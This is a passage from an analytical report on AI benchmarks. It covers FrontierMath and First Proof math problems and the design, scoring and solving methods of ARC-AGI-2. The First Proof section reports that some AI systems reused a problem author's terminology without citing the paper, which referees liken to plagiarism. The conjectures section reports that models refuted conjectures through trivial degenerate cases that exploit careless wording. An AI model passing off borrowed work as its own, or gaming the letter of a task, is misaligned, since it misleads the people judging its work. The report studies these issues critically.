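Further attempts, many with larger budgets, raised the total to five problems. Total spending rose from roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run to over $220,000, so the three additional solutions cost about $67,000 each. Of the 63 problems still unsolved, 56 had two to five completed attempts each. All 172 attempts failed, which suggests an average success rate below 2% per attempt. Many of these problems were out of reach at that budget, and a few more tries would probably not have helped.

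By 29 October, different people and systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in OpenAI's October release. The total is therefore not a single model's score, but it does show that the 3% soon understated what AI could do. The average computing cost in OpenAI's release was of the same order as the benchmark's $300, so spending per attempt is unlikely to be the main explanation. OpenAI's model may have been stronger, and it didn't have to write every proof in Lean.

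No model that Epoch AI had evaluated by that date had training data recent enough to include these solutions. Later models will, and Epoch AI plans to compare them only on problems still open when their training data ended.

### Nine of ten unpublished problems

The second batch of First Proof, in mid-2026, tested four systems on ten problems, and referees accepted a solution from at least one system for seven of them. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that, to try to exclude problems with known solutions, contributors first gave their problems to several leading models for half an hour each, under an agreement that the models' providers would keep no data. Two problems were dropped because a model found that existing results answered them immediately or with little extra work. In this screening, the models solved none of the ten remaining problems,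 which made the batch harder than a random selection of such problems would have been.

For the third batch, in October, the organisers penalised wrong answers to encourage systems to submit nothing when they were unsure. First Proof (2026) reports nine correct solutions from ProofCouncil, an academic harness that calls GPT-6 Astra many times, and seven from GPT-6 Astra alone. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the other scores as four for MerLean, three for Siege and zero for Humanize. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems. Humanize uses Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Every problem had at least one correct solution.

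Ten problems are too few to separate the top two systems. If ProofCouncil solved everything that GPT-6 Astra did and two more, its lead could easily be luck, because with two equally good systems, both extra problems would go to the same one half the time. The difference between seven and zero is much harder to attribute to luck, since equally good systems would produce a result that one-sided less than 2% of the time.

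ProofCouncil cost $1,888 for the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra $36. Getting two more correct answers thus took about 50 times as much money.

### How the choice of problems affects the success rate

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) picked 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers, whereas Bloom chose hard problems and First Proof's contributors chose ones they had solved. Jenne's team gave each conjecture to GPT-5.6 Sol, then gave the ones it failed on to a more expensive version of that model, and the remaining ones to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The median cost of each pass was under $2 per conjecture.

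The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, and 84% of these passed a check by a fresh copy of the model that produced them. Since both copies may make the same mistakes, Jenne and colleagues warn against reading this as a rate of newly solved problems. Even so, the result differs greatly from the others.

| Problems | Who chose them | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, third batch (GPT-6 Astra) | Mathematicians who had solved them | 7 of 10 | 70% |
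| Conjectures from recent papers (Jenne and colleagues) | Random selection | About 105 of 200 | 52% |
| October release (full solutions) | OpenAI | About 234 of 4,000 | 6% |
| FrontierMath Erdős (GPT-6 Astra) | Bloom | 2 of 68 | 3% |

The models and budgets differed, but the choice of problems probably explains much of the range. A conjecture in a recent paper may be open only because nobody has seriously tried to settle it. By the time of the test, later papers had already settled nine of the conjectures for which the models gave proofs.

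Many of the counterexamples also relied on careless wording. The models refuted one conjecture with a graph with a single vertex and another with the trivial group, which has only one element. The mathematicians who posed those conjectures almost certainly meant to exclude such cases. A proof checker would accept these answers because it checks the conjecture as written, so a benchmark that uses a proof checker needs someone like Bloom to check the wording first.

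### Telling a new idea from a repackaged one

Bloom and Adamczewski caution that solving an open problem doesn't guarantee a significant new idea. A small, overlooked change to existing methods may solve even a famously hard problem. Experts may need a long time to work out whether a solution contains a significant new idea or only such a change.

One of GPT-6 Astra's five solutions, a proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, shows why. The conjecture is about graphs, which are sets of points, called vertices, with edges that join some pairs of them. A tree is a connected graph without loops. The conjecture is that a graph with *n* vertices and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* vertices. The case *k* = 3 is easy. With more than *n*/2 edges, two of them must share a vertex, and together they form the only possible tree with three vertices.

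For the general case, put the vertices in some order and pick any position after the first. GPT-6 Astra's proof counts the combinations of an order and a position for which an edge joins the vertex in that position to the first vertex. If the graph has *m* edges, the count is exactly

2*m* × (*n* − 1)!

where (*n* − 1)! is the number of ways to order *n* − 1 things. The proof then takes any tree *T* with *k* vertices and shows, by building the tree up step by step, that the same count is at most

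*C*(*T*) + (*k* − 2) × *n*!

Here *C*(*T*) is the number of combinations in which the vertices up to the chosen position contain a copy of *T* with its root at the first vertex. If the graph contains no copy of *T*, then *C*(*T*) is zero, and so

2*m* × (*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2) × *n*!

Dividing both sides by 2(*n* − 1)! gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2. Any graph with more edges than this must therefore contain *T*.

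The proof uses two standard techniques, counting one thing in two ways and building up a tree step by step, but for more than 60 years nobody had found the right thing to count. It is partly a matter of definition whether finding it was a new idea or a clever use of old ones. But the model can't have found it by recalling a proof of the conjecture, unless one had gone unnoticed all that time.

Another of the five solutions provides a different kind of evidence against recall. The problem concerns the primes that divide the sum of at least one pair of numbers in a set of *n* whole numbers. In 1934 Erdős and Paul Turán proved that the number of such primes grows at least as fast as log *n*, and Erdős later asked whether it grows faster. GPT-6 Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √*n*. Its four successful attempts contained what appear to be three distinct proofs, and two of them gave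 weaker bounds. A model that had memorised a lost solution would more likely have repeated the same argument.

Referees and specialists have found both adapted and original arguments in other AI proofs. Three AI systems in First Proof's second batch solved one problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar one. Some reused the author's terminology and labels without citing the paper, which Abouzaid and colleagues would call plagiarism in a human submission. But on a problem about randomly evolving systems, one AI system's approach differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. In the third batch, referees judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, and missing citations make it harder to tell how much of an argument is new.

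The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a personal speciality in two solutions from OpenAI's October release. Both replace one kind of geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. The technique was already known, but its use on these problems was new. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer says the two problems "could not be farther apart" and calls both solutions deeply creative.

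The October result on the Riemann hypothesis is similarly hard to classify. Its paper describes the contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But it also establishes a new sieve, a tool for counting primes. The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, thought nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the full hypothesis.

In July Epoch AI judged that even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques, and that developing new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward. None of the three benchmarks requires that step, because nobody knows in advance which open problems need new theory. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a more direct test proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak. A system would receive only the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, with no outside data or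 theory, and would have to decide whether it is true. Mathematicians proved the conjecture in the 1970s using elaborate new geometry, so the system would have to rebuild that theory or find another way.

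## Puzzles with a new rule in every task (ARC-AGI-2)

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles from the non-profit ARC Prize. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Knowledge of science or advanced mathematics doesn't help, so a high score is hard to explain by what a model has read. In May 2025 the best models solved 3% of the puzzles. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 95%, according to OpenAI.

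### How a puzzle works

A puzzle usually has two to five example pairs of input and output grids, followed by one or more test inputs without an output. Grids have at most 30 × 30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver gets two attempts at each test grid, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. A 10 × 10 grid can be coloured in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, so guessing scores effectively 0%, compared with 25% on GPQA Diamond. Because the colours are only symbols, a model that can't process images can still take the test.

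*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) opens with a puzzle about holes, and a smaller version shows how the format works. In the first example, the input has a red rectangle with one hole and a green rectangle with two, above two grey shapes. In the output, the smaller shape, which has one hole, has turned red, and the larger one, which has two, has turned green. The rule could be that small shapes turn red, that shapes with one hole turn red, or that each shape takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes.

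In the second example, the rectangle with one hole is blue and the one with two is yellow. The larger shape has one hole and turns blue, and the smaller shape has two and turns yellow. Neither the smaller shape nor the one-holed shape turns red, so only the matching rule is left. The test input has a red rectangle with two holes and a green one with three. The solver must colour the two-holed shape red and the three-holed shape green, although the two-holed shape turned green in the first example and yellow in the second.

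To solve this, a person has to see a patch of touching cells as one object, know what a hole is, and count to three. Chollet calls such abilities *core knowledge* and tries to make the puzzles depend on nothing else. It includes counting, basic geometry such as symmetry and whether a shape is connected, and the ideas that objects persist and that actions can have goals. A thousand public training puzzles introduce these ideas to anyone building a solver.

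### What was wrong with ARC-AGI-1

Chollet published the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1, in the same format in 2019. Developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best scores were still only about 34%.

Many of the puzzles could nevertheless be solved by brute force. A search program can start from a list of simple operations, such as rotating, cropping or filling a shape, and try every combination until one turns all the example inputs into their outputs. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 two-step combinations, which a computer can test quickly, but 10 billion five-step ones. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, notes that most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles need only one or two steps.

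The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the private puzzles. All the entries combined solved 49%, mostly with variations on brute-force search. No single program came close to that total, but Chollet and colleagues still took it as a sign that nearly half of the set might be solvable with computing power rather than reasoning.

Scores on different sets weren't comparable either, because the public test puzzles were easier than the private ones. The private set had also become less secret, because four competitions used the same 100 puzzles and revealed about 10,000 scores on them. If a team adds a routine for mirror symmetry and its score rises by two points, it has learned that the hidden set probably contains such puzzles. Over thousands of submissions, teams can fit their programs to the 100 puzzles without seeing them.

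### Rules that interact, depend on context or define their own symbols

For ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in March 2025, ARC Prize removed every test puzzle that any entry had solved in 2020 and added harder ones. In one of these, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In another, each object's position depends on where the previous one went, so the solver must place them in order. In a third, the solver stacks shapes on the side of the grid indicated by the colour of their outline. The puzzle about holes uses symbols, such as a red rectangle with one hole, that have a meaning only in that grid.

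The team also looked for puzzles that were too alike. If one program would probably solve two of them, they kept only one.

People take at least five times as long on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, using either of two estimates for ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical paper on ARC Prize's next benchmark, gives averages of about 30 seconds per puzzle for ARC-AGI-1 and 300 for ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues' own study gives a lower figure for ARC-AGI-2, 2.7 minutes (about 160 seconds). That study included many candidate puzzles that were left out of the benchmark, which may account for some of the difference.

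The winning program from 2020 scored 17% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Part of that fall was inevitable, because ARC Prize had removed the puzzles that this program could solve. A newer program is a fairer test of whether the puzzles resist search. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes one that has no neural network and searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. It solved 16 of the 120 public test puzzles (13%), using 30 seconds of processor time on each.

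### Public, semi-private and private sets

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page lists four sets.

| Set | Puzzles | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,000 | Everyone |
| Public | 120 | Everyone |
| Semi-private | 120 | Companies' models, during official tests, and competition entries |
| Private | 120 | Competition entries only |

The training puzzles range from very easy to very hard. ARC Prize matched the three test sets so that people's average accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point between them. A model that has trained on none of the three should therefore score about the same on each. Competition entries run without internet access, and in 2025 teams saw their scores on the private set only after the contest closed, so they could not use those scores to tune their programs.

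ARC Prize's verified scores for commercial models come from the semi-private set. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, a model receives the puzzle and returns a grid, without web search or the ability to run code. ARC Prize runs each configuration once, spending no more than $10,000, and calculates the cost per puzzle from the model developer's retail prices. It accepts donations from AI companies but, unlike Epoch AI in its arrangement with OpenAI over FrontierMath, gives donors no access to the hidden puzzles.

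The companies must agree not to keep the puzzles, and ARC Prize watches for leaks by comparing public and semi-private scores. A model that has trained on the public puzzles should do better on those, and if the gap later shrinks, the semi-private set may have leaked too. This check is weak for ARC-AGI-2 because the two sets are equally hard, so a model will show no gap whether it has seen both sets or neither.

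Small gaps are also uninformative because they can arise by chance. To verify an outside team's score, ARC Prize requires the public and semi-private results to be within 3 points of each other (10 for ARC-AGI-1). If the two sets are treated as random samples of 120 puzzles each, the gap for a system that can solve half of such puzzles has a standard error of 6.5 points. A system with no advantage on the public set would therefore exceed the 3-point limit more often than not. Matching the sets for difficulty reduces the standard error, though probably not by enough to make the rule reliable.

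### Why every puzzle is solvable but people average about 60%

Between November 2024 and May 2025, ARC Prize tested 407 members of the public, mostly in San Diego. They worked alone at a computer for 90 minutes, for $115 to $150 plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. Two to ten people tried each puzzle that ended up in the test sets, and ARC Prize kept a puzzle only if at least two of them solved it within two attempts. (The paper's initial filter was slightly looser, because for a puzzle with several test grids, solving one of them was enough.)

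This is the basis for the claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, which does not mean that anyone scored 100%. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* page puts the average human score at 60%. The two figures are compatible because the first counts puzzles that at least two people solved, while the second averages individual scores. If eight people try a puzzle and each has a 60% chance of solving it, there is a 99% chance that at least two will succeed, so nearly all such puzzles pass the filter. Even a puzzle that only one person in five can solve has a 62% chance of passing if ten people try it. The 100% is similar to a pass@k score, with different people in place of repeated attempts by one model.

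Other averages from the same study depend on what is counted. People solved 62% of all the test grids they tried, including those from puzzles that ARC Prize later dropped, and 66% of the grids in the final selection. The average is 75% if each puzzle counts equally. If only two people tried a puzzle, ARC Prize kept it only if both solved it. Those puzzles therefore all have perfect scores, which probably explains some of the increase.

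These averages may understate what people can do. The study counted viewing a puzzle for more than five seconds as an attempt, and the $5 bonus gave people a reason to skip hard puzzles for easier ones. The median time on a test grid was 2.3 minutes. Someone with an hour for each puzzle would probably do better, and a reasoning model can use far more computation on a puzzle than it needs for a first guess.

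Participants' occupation, programming experience and mathematical background had no clear relationship with their success on the puzzles. A strong effect would probably have shown up among 407 people, so the result supports the claim that the puzzles need little specialist knowledge.

The human study also makes errors in the answer key unlikely. For each puzzle, at least two people independently produced the official output, cell for cell, which would rarely happen if that output were wrong. FrontierMath's reviewers had no such quick check. A model's remaining failures on ARC-AGI-2 are therefore more likely to be the model's mistakes rather than errors in the key.

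### From 3% to 95%

OpenAI's o3 was the first model to do well on ARC-AGI-1. In late 2024 a preview version scored 76% on the semi-private set at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% at about $20,000 per puzzle with much more test-time compute. Running all 100 puzzles would have cost about $20,000 at the lower setting and $2 million at the higher one, both above ARC Prize's current limit. The version OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting. As with FrontierMath, the first announced result was for a stronger system than the one customers got.

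The same released version of o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise, so in May 2025 no model had shown a clear ability to solve the new puzzles. The table shows later results.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (medium) | 3.0% | – | ARC Prize, semi-private set |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | ARC Prize, semi-private set |
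| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | – | Developer's own figure |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 61.4% | $0.04 | ARC Prize, semi-private set |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | – | OpenAI's own figure |

Opus 4.5's score was the highest ARC Prize had verified for a commercial model by then. The GPT-5.5 score appears in TAAFT's *ARC-AGI-2*, a directory of benchmark results that also lists 83.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro. By spring 2026, then, the best models scored well above the average person in ARC Prize's study.

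OpenAI's table lists Astra at 95.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5%, Claude Opus 5 at 90.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 90.0%, but does not specify which puzzle set Astra's score comes from. With 120 puzzles, the standard error of a 95% score is 2 points, so the order of these models is uncertain. OpenAI reports each model's best score across all levels of reasoning effort. This raises the scores a little, because the highest of several noisy results tends to be a lucky one. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved one public puzzle, number 0934a4d8, at its high setting but failed it at both the low and the maximum settings.

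Extra reasoning helps on average. According to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* page, that model scored 46.0% on the semi-private set at its low reasoning setting, 56.0% at high and 61.4% at maximum.

High scores no longer require enormous spending, and the fall in cost is as striking as the rise in scores. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 for 2 cents a puzzle. Less than two years earlier, o3's preview cost a million times as much for about the same score. On ARC-AGI-2, DeepSeek V4 Flash beat Opus 4.5 by 24 points at under a fiftieth of the price. ARC Prize reports cost next to every score because brute-force search could solve any of these puzzles with unlimited computing, and because Chollet defines intelligence in terms of efficiency.

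People already cost more than models by the end of 2025. Participants solved about 16 test grids per session, so each grid cost $7 to $9 before bonuses, while Opus 4.5 cost $5.85 per solved puzzle, including failures. But this compares the fee paid to participants with the retail price of a model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* points out that the fee mostly pays for people's time, and that the electricity to power a brain for a 90-minute session would cost about 0.6 cents. Measured by electricity, people are still far cheaper than DeepSeek's model.

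### What a correct grid is evidence of

A high score on the semi-private set shows that a model can infer a rule from a few examples and apply it without a mistake. If the set has stayed secret, the model can't have memorised the answers. It also can't have looked up the method in a research paper, which models did with some of the physics and FrontierMath problems.

ARC Prize's scoring, like FrontierMath's marking program, checks only the answer, so a correct grid does not prove that the model found the intended rule. In the puzzle about holes, a solver could rank the shapes and the rectangles by their number of holes and pair them off in order. That produces the right output in both examples and in the test, but it would fail if one of the rectangles had no matching shape.

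Each puzzle has a new rule, but all the puzzles share a format. Over a thousand public puzzles use the same grids, colours and kinds of object, and developers can generate many more to train on. In Chollet's terms, practising on these puzzles lowers the test's generalisation difficulty even if none of the hidden puzzles leak.

Leaks are unlikely to explain the general rise in scores, because programs have also improved on the private set, which ARC Prize never sends to AI companies. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four competition teams had passed 85% on that set by December 2026, with a best score of 91.25%.

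The solver also knows in advance that every puzzle has a rule, that the examples contain all the information needed to find it, and that the goal is to produce the missing grid. Outside a test, people often have to decide what to look at and what they are trying to achieve before they can look for a rule. ARC Prize built the games in ARC-AGI-3 to test this ability.

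## How systems came to solve ARC-AGI-2

The examples in an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle include their answers, so a solver can test a proposed rule on them before applying it to the test grid. Most of the successful methods propose a rule, check it against the examples, improve it and check again, a procedure that Chollet and colleagues call a *refinement loop*.

What a method starts with determines how much of its score could come from memory. Some methods rely on a language model trained on a large part of the internet, while one starts every puzzle with a tiny network of random weights.

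### Long chains of reasoning

A commercial reasoning model receives the grids as rows of numbers, one for each colour. In its working, it writes out a possible rule, applies it to the examples, and tries something else if the result doesn't match. Chollet and colleagues print an excerpt in which Claude Opus 4.5 notices that its solution breaks a requirement and decides to "explore alternative arrangements". No outside program checks the rule, so the model has to catch its own mistakes before it writes the final grid as its answer.

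Longer chains of reasoning leave more room for corrections. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, cite ARC Prize's tests of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba. It scored 22.8% at a low reasoning setting and 42.4% at a very high one, which cost $0.45 a puzzle. In Nguyen and Trinh's own runs, the model was rarely right when it reached its token limit and had to answer.

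In December 2025 GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% on ARC-AGI-2 at $15.72 a puzzle, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*. By November 2026 the highest score in ARC Prize's *Results* was 95.8%, for GPT-6.2.

### Refinement loops around a commercial model

The company Poetiq moved the checking from the model to separate software. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, the model writes a program for the puzzle's rule, and the software runs it, checks the result and has the model fix any errors. The software then combines the results of several such runs.

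ARC Prize verified that this loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to about $31. On 120 puzzles, that means solving about 28 more for an extra $3,600, or roughly $130 per additional puzzle solved. Poetiq reported similar gains with Claude Opus 4.5 at about twice the cost.

Gemini 3 Pro's weights were the same with and without the loop, so the loop can't have taught it anything about the puzzles beforehand. The model could probably already find many of these rules some of the time, and checking them against the examples helped the software identify the correct ones. Chollet and colleagues likewise describe such loops as a way to make a model more reliable, but say the model still needs enough knowledge of the kind of task.

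A program can pass the check by reproducing every example and still fail on the test grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) therefore describes a system in which models propose answers using text, images and code, and another model reads the reasoning behind all the proposals and picks among them. In February 2026 this system scored 72.9% on the semi-private set at $38.99 per puzzle, the highest verified score at the time. It scored 76.1% on the public set, a difference of about four puzzles, so there is little reason to suspect that it was fitted to the public puzzles.

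GPT-5.2 Pro soon matched Poetiq's 54% at about half the cost, without an outside loop. ARC Prize expected AI companies to build similar loops into their own systems.

### Evolving a population of programs

An evolutionary search keeps a collection of candidate solutions, scores them on the task's examples, and produces new candidates by changing the best ones. A language model makes the changes, so they are more sensible than random edits. A program that gets 95 of 100 cells right is a better starting point than one that gets 40, even though ARC Prize would mark both wrong.

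In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman reports a score of 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, up from a previous best of 25%. Berman's earlier system evolved Python functions. The new one evolved instructions in plain English, which can express a rule such as "move each shape into the hole it fits" in one sentence instead of many lines of code. But a computer can't run English directly, so a language model has to carry out the instructions, and it may make mistakes.

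Another 2025 entrant, Pang, kept Python but had the system build a library of useful pieces of code as it went, so that later searches could start from larger building blocks. SOAR, by Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, improves the language model that writes the programs. After a round of search, it trains the model on the programs the search produced, then searches again. According to ARC Prize, this brought open models up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1 without using any solutions written by people.

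That success did not carry over easily to the harder puzzles. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes three months of work extending SOAR to ARC-AGI-2, which ended with a score of 1.67%, or two puzzles out of 120. An evolutionary search has little to select from if none of the first programs is even partly right.

The approach has since scored much higher with better models. Imbue (2026) used an evolutionary search to multiply the score of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, by 2.8 and that of Gemini 3 Flash by 1.8. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it reached 95%. These scores are on the public set, whose answers anyone can download. Imbue asked for a semi-private score, but ARC Prize had paused testing of outside entries. The 95% is therefore weaker evidence than Poetiq's 54%, although memorised answers alone wouldn't explain why the search helped so much.

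### Training on the puzzle in hand

Test-time training adjusts a model's weights for each puzzle. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA, competing as NVARC, used it to win the 2025 competition. They scored 24.03% on the private set at a cost of $0.20 a puzzle.

They did the compute-intensive work in advance. They generated large numbers of synthetic puzzles, combined them with existing puzzle collections, and trained a four-billion-parameter language model on 3.26 million samples. The model learned to write the output grid without first stating a rule.

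During the competition, the software trains the model further on the examples from one hidden puzzle. It usually turns these examples into practice questions. If there are four, it can hide the output of one and use the other three as examples, then do the same with each of the rest. Rotating, reflecting or recolouring the grids produces many more questions. The training changes only a set of extra weights specific to that puzzle.

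To choose an answer, NVARC followed a design by an earlier team, the ARChitects. The software builds candidate grids piece by piece and drops any whose probability falls below a cut-off. It then rotates and reflects the whole puzzle and has the model rate each candidate again in every view. Most rules still make sense when the puzzle is rotated, so the right answer should be plausible in every view. Suppose the model gives one candidate a probability of 40% in the original view but 1% after a rotation, and gives another 20% in both. Multiplying these gives 0.4% for the first and 4% for the second, so the software chooses the second.

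Cole and Osman, who competed as MindsAI, used a simpler version that solves many altered copies of a puzzle, reverses the alteration on each answer, and picks the most common answer. In *Don’t throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), they report that this multiplied their score on ARC-AGI-1's private set by 2.6 and that test-time training multiplied it by a further 3, an almost eightfold increase without any new puzzles from outside the test. Their 2025 entry came third with 12.64% on ARC-AGI-2.

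The ARChitects came second that year, with 16.53%. They had switched to a language model that fills in hidden cells of the grid, and had given it a way to go back and improve its guesses. An ordinary language model writes the cells in order and can't change one after writing it.

### Small networks without a language model

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters, fewer than a five-hundredth of NVARC's. It has never trained on language. The network holds the puzzle *x*, its current answer *y* and a scratchpad of numbers *z*, and repeats two operations:

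*z* ← *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*), several times in a row

*y* ← *f*(*y*, *z*)

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one small network to improve its answer over up to 16 rounds. In each round, the network updates a scratchpad by comparing the puzzle with the current answer, then uses the scratchpad to improve the answer. TRM solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2.

Chollet and colleagues class TRM as a method without pre-training. TRM isn't pre-trained on text, but the label could mislead readers about its training on puzzles. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that TRM is trained with 100,000 passes over a collection of puzzles, including ARC Prize's own and a related set called ConceptARC. A network trained this way can reuse on one puzzle what it learned from another.

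The successor in that paper scored 8.3%, 0.5 points above TRM's exact score, a difference of less than one puzzle out of 120. URM, another network in the same family, reached 16.0% with twice as many layers and passes, so TRM had not reached the limit of this approach.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on the examples from the training and evaluation puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Each puzzle had its own learned label, so the network could learn what the puzzles had in common and still keep their rules separate. It matched TRM on ARC-AGI-1 and scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. One reason Vakde gives for using these puzzles is that every concept in the evaluation set also appears in the training set, so a new puzzle combines familiar concepts in a new way.

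### CompressARC and the shortest description

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, lacks even that source of knowledge. For each puzzle, it trains a new network on that puzzle alone, starting from 76,000 random weights.

Its principle is called minimum description length: the best explanation of some data is the one that makes the data shortest to write down. For a rule *r* and the known grids *D*,

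total length = *L*(*r*) + *L*(*D* | *r*)

where *L*(*r*) is the number of bits needed to state the rule and *L*(*D* | *r*) is the number needed to specify the grids for someone who already knows it. If the rule gives the true colour of a cell a probability *P*, that cell costs −log₂ *P* bits.

Suppose a puzzle has three example outputs of 10 × 10 cells. Without a rule, all ten colours are equally likely, so encoding each cell takes 3.3 bits and encoding all 300 takes about 997. A rule that gives every correct colour a 99% probability lowers this to about 4 bits. If the rule takes 150 bits to state, the total is about 154. A "rule" that lists the three grids predicts them perfectly, but stating it takes about 997 bits, so memorising the examples doesn't shorten the description.

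There are far too many possible rules to try them all. Liao and Gu therefore replaced the search with a quantity that ordinary neural network training can reduce step by step. In outline, it is

loss = KL(*q*(*z*) ‖ *p*(*z*)) − E[log *P*(*D* | *z*, *w*)] + *R*(*w*)

Here *w* stands for the network's weights, and *z* is a set of noisy numbers from which the network produces the grids. The first term measures how much information *z* carries by comparing its distribution *q* with pure noise, *p*. The second is the average code length of the known grids, given *z* and *w*, and the third penalises complicated weights. The first and third terms correspond to *L*(*r*), and the second to *L*(*D* | *r*).

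The missing output is not part of *D*, so it has no effect on the loss. The network still produces a grid in that position, and this grid is its answer. If training has found a short description of the examples, that description probably contains the rule, which also determines the missing grid.

CompressARC takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

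AlexNot, the program by Case and Danger that solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, uses the same principle without a neural network. It runs an evolutionary search for programs with low error and low complexity. Hand-written detectors for patterns such as shapes or symmetry guide the changes it tries. Each puzzle costs $0.000035, less than 1/5,000 of NVARC's cost per puzzle.

Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC's system and scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. They take this as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together, but the gain may be small. Nguyen and Trinh ran the model that NVARC later released and got 28.96% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.94 points between identical runs. If Case and Danger used that version, their 2.6-point gain could easily be luck.

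### The 2026 competition

For 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on the private set and required winners to publish all their code. Faisal reports that four teams passed that target in the results of 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. A year earlier, NVARC had won with 24.03%.

Chen's score on 120 puzzles has a standard error of 2.6 points, so it is only slightly below what the best commercial models achieve on the semi-private set. Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) explains how the system works, but the competition's limits rule out some explanations. An entry runs offline, so it can't call a commercial model or look anything up. It runs on four graphics processors with 24 gigabytes of memory each and has 12 hours for 240 hidden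 puzzles, an average of three minutes per puzzle.

Nguyen and Trinh, who also entered the competition, describe working within those limits. Qwen3.8-27B can generate about 21 million tokens in 12 hours. The 240 puzzles contain about 340 test grids, so each grid gets around 62,000 tokens, which is enough for one long attempt but not two. Their software therefore starts a long first attempt at every grid before it starts any second attempt. After each answer, the model writes a Python program that implements the puzzle's rule, and the software runs it on the examples. If the program solves the examples, it supplies a second answer, which is usually right.

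These changes, together with training on 1,036 of the model's own correct solutions, raised its score from 26.81% to 44.03%. Most of the gain came from how the software ran the model. The final score is close to the 42.4% that ARC Prize measured for the original model without a time limit, so the entrants had mainly found a way to fit the model's existing ability into 12 hours.

Nguyen and Trinh got their best result with a larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It has 125 billion parameters, divided into many blocks called experts, but uses only 6 billion parameters for any one token. All the parameters still take up memory, so Nguyen and Trinh cut the experts from 512 per layer to 296, removing those that mattered least for this work. The freed memory let the model work on more puzzles at once. With a tool for checking programs, it scored 56.67% on the semi-private set. Chen's score was almost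 35 points higher, so these techniques can't fully explain it.

Faisal reports that a much smaller model, with 76 million parameters and trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, which despite its name uses the hidden semi-private puzzles. The model beat NVARC's 2025 score with about a fiftieth of the parameters.

### How much each system could have remembered

The systems can be ordered roughly by how much they had trained on before they met a hidden puzzle.

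| System | Training material besides the puzzle itself | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | None | about 4% |
| AlexNot | None, but its authors wrote pattern detectors by hand | 13% (public set) |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Other puzzles of the same kind | 8% |
| NVARC | General text, then 3.26 million puzzle samples | 24% |
| GPT-6.2 | A very large body of text, possibly including the public puzzles | 95.8% |

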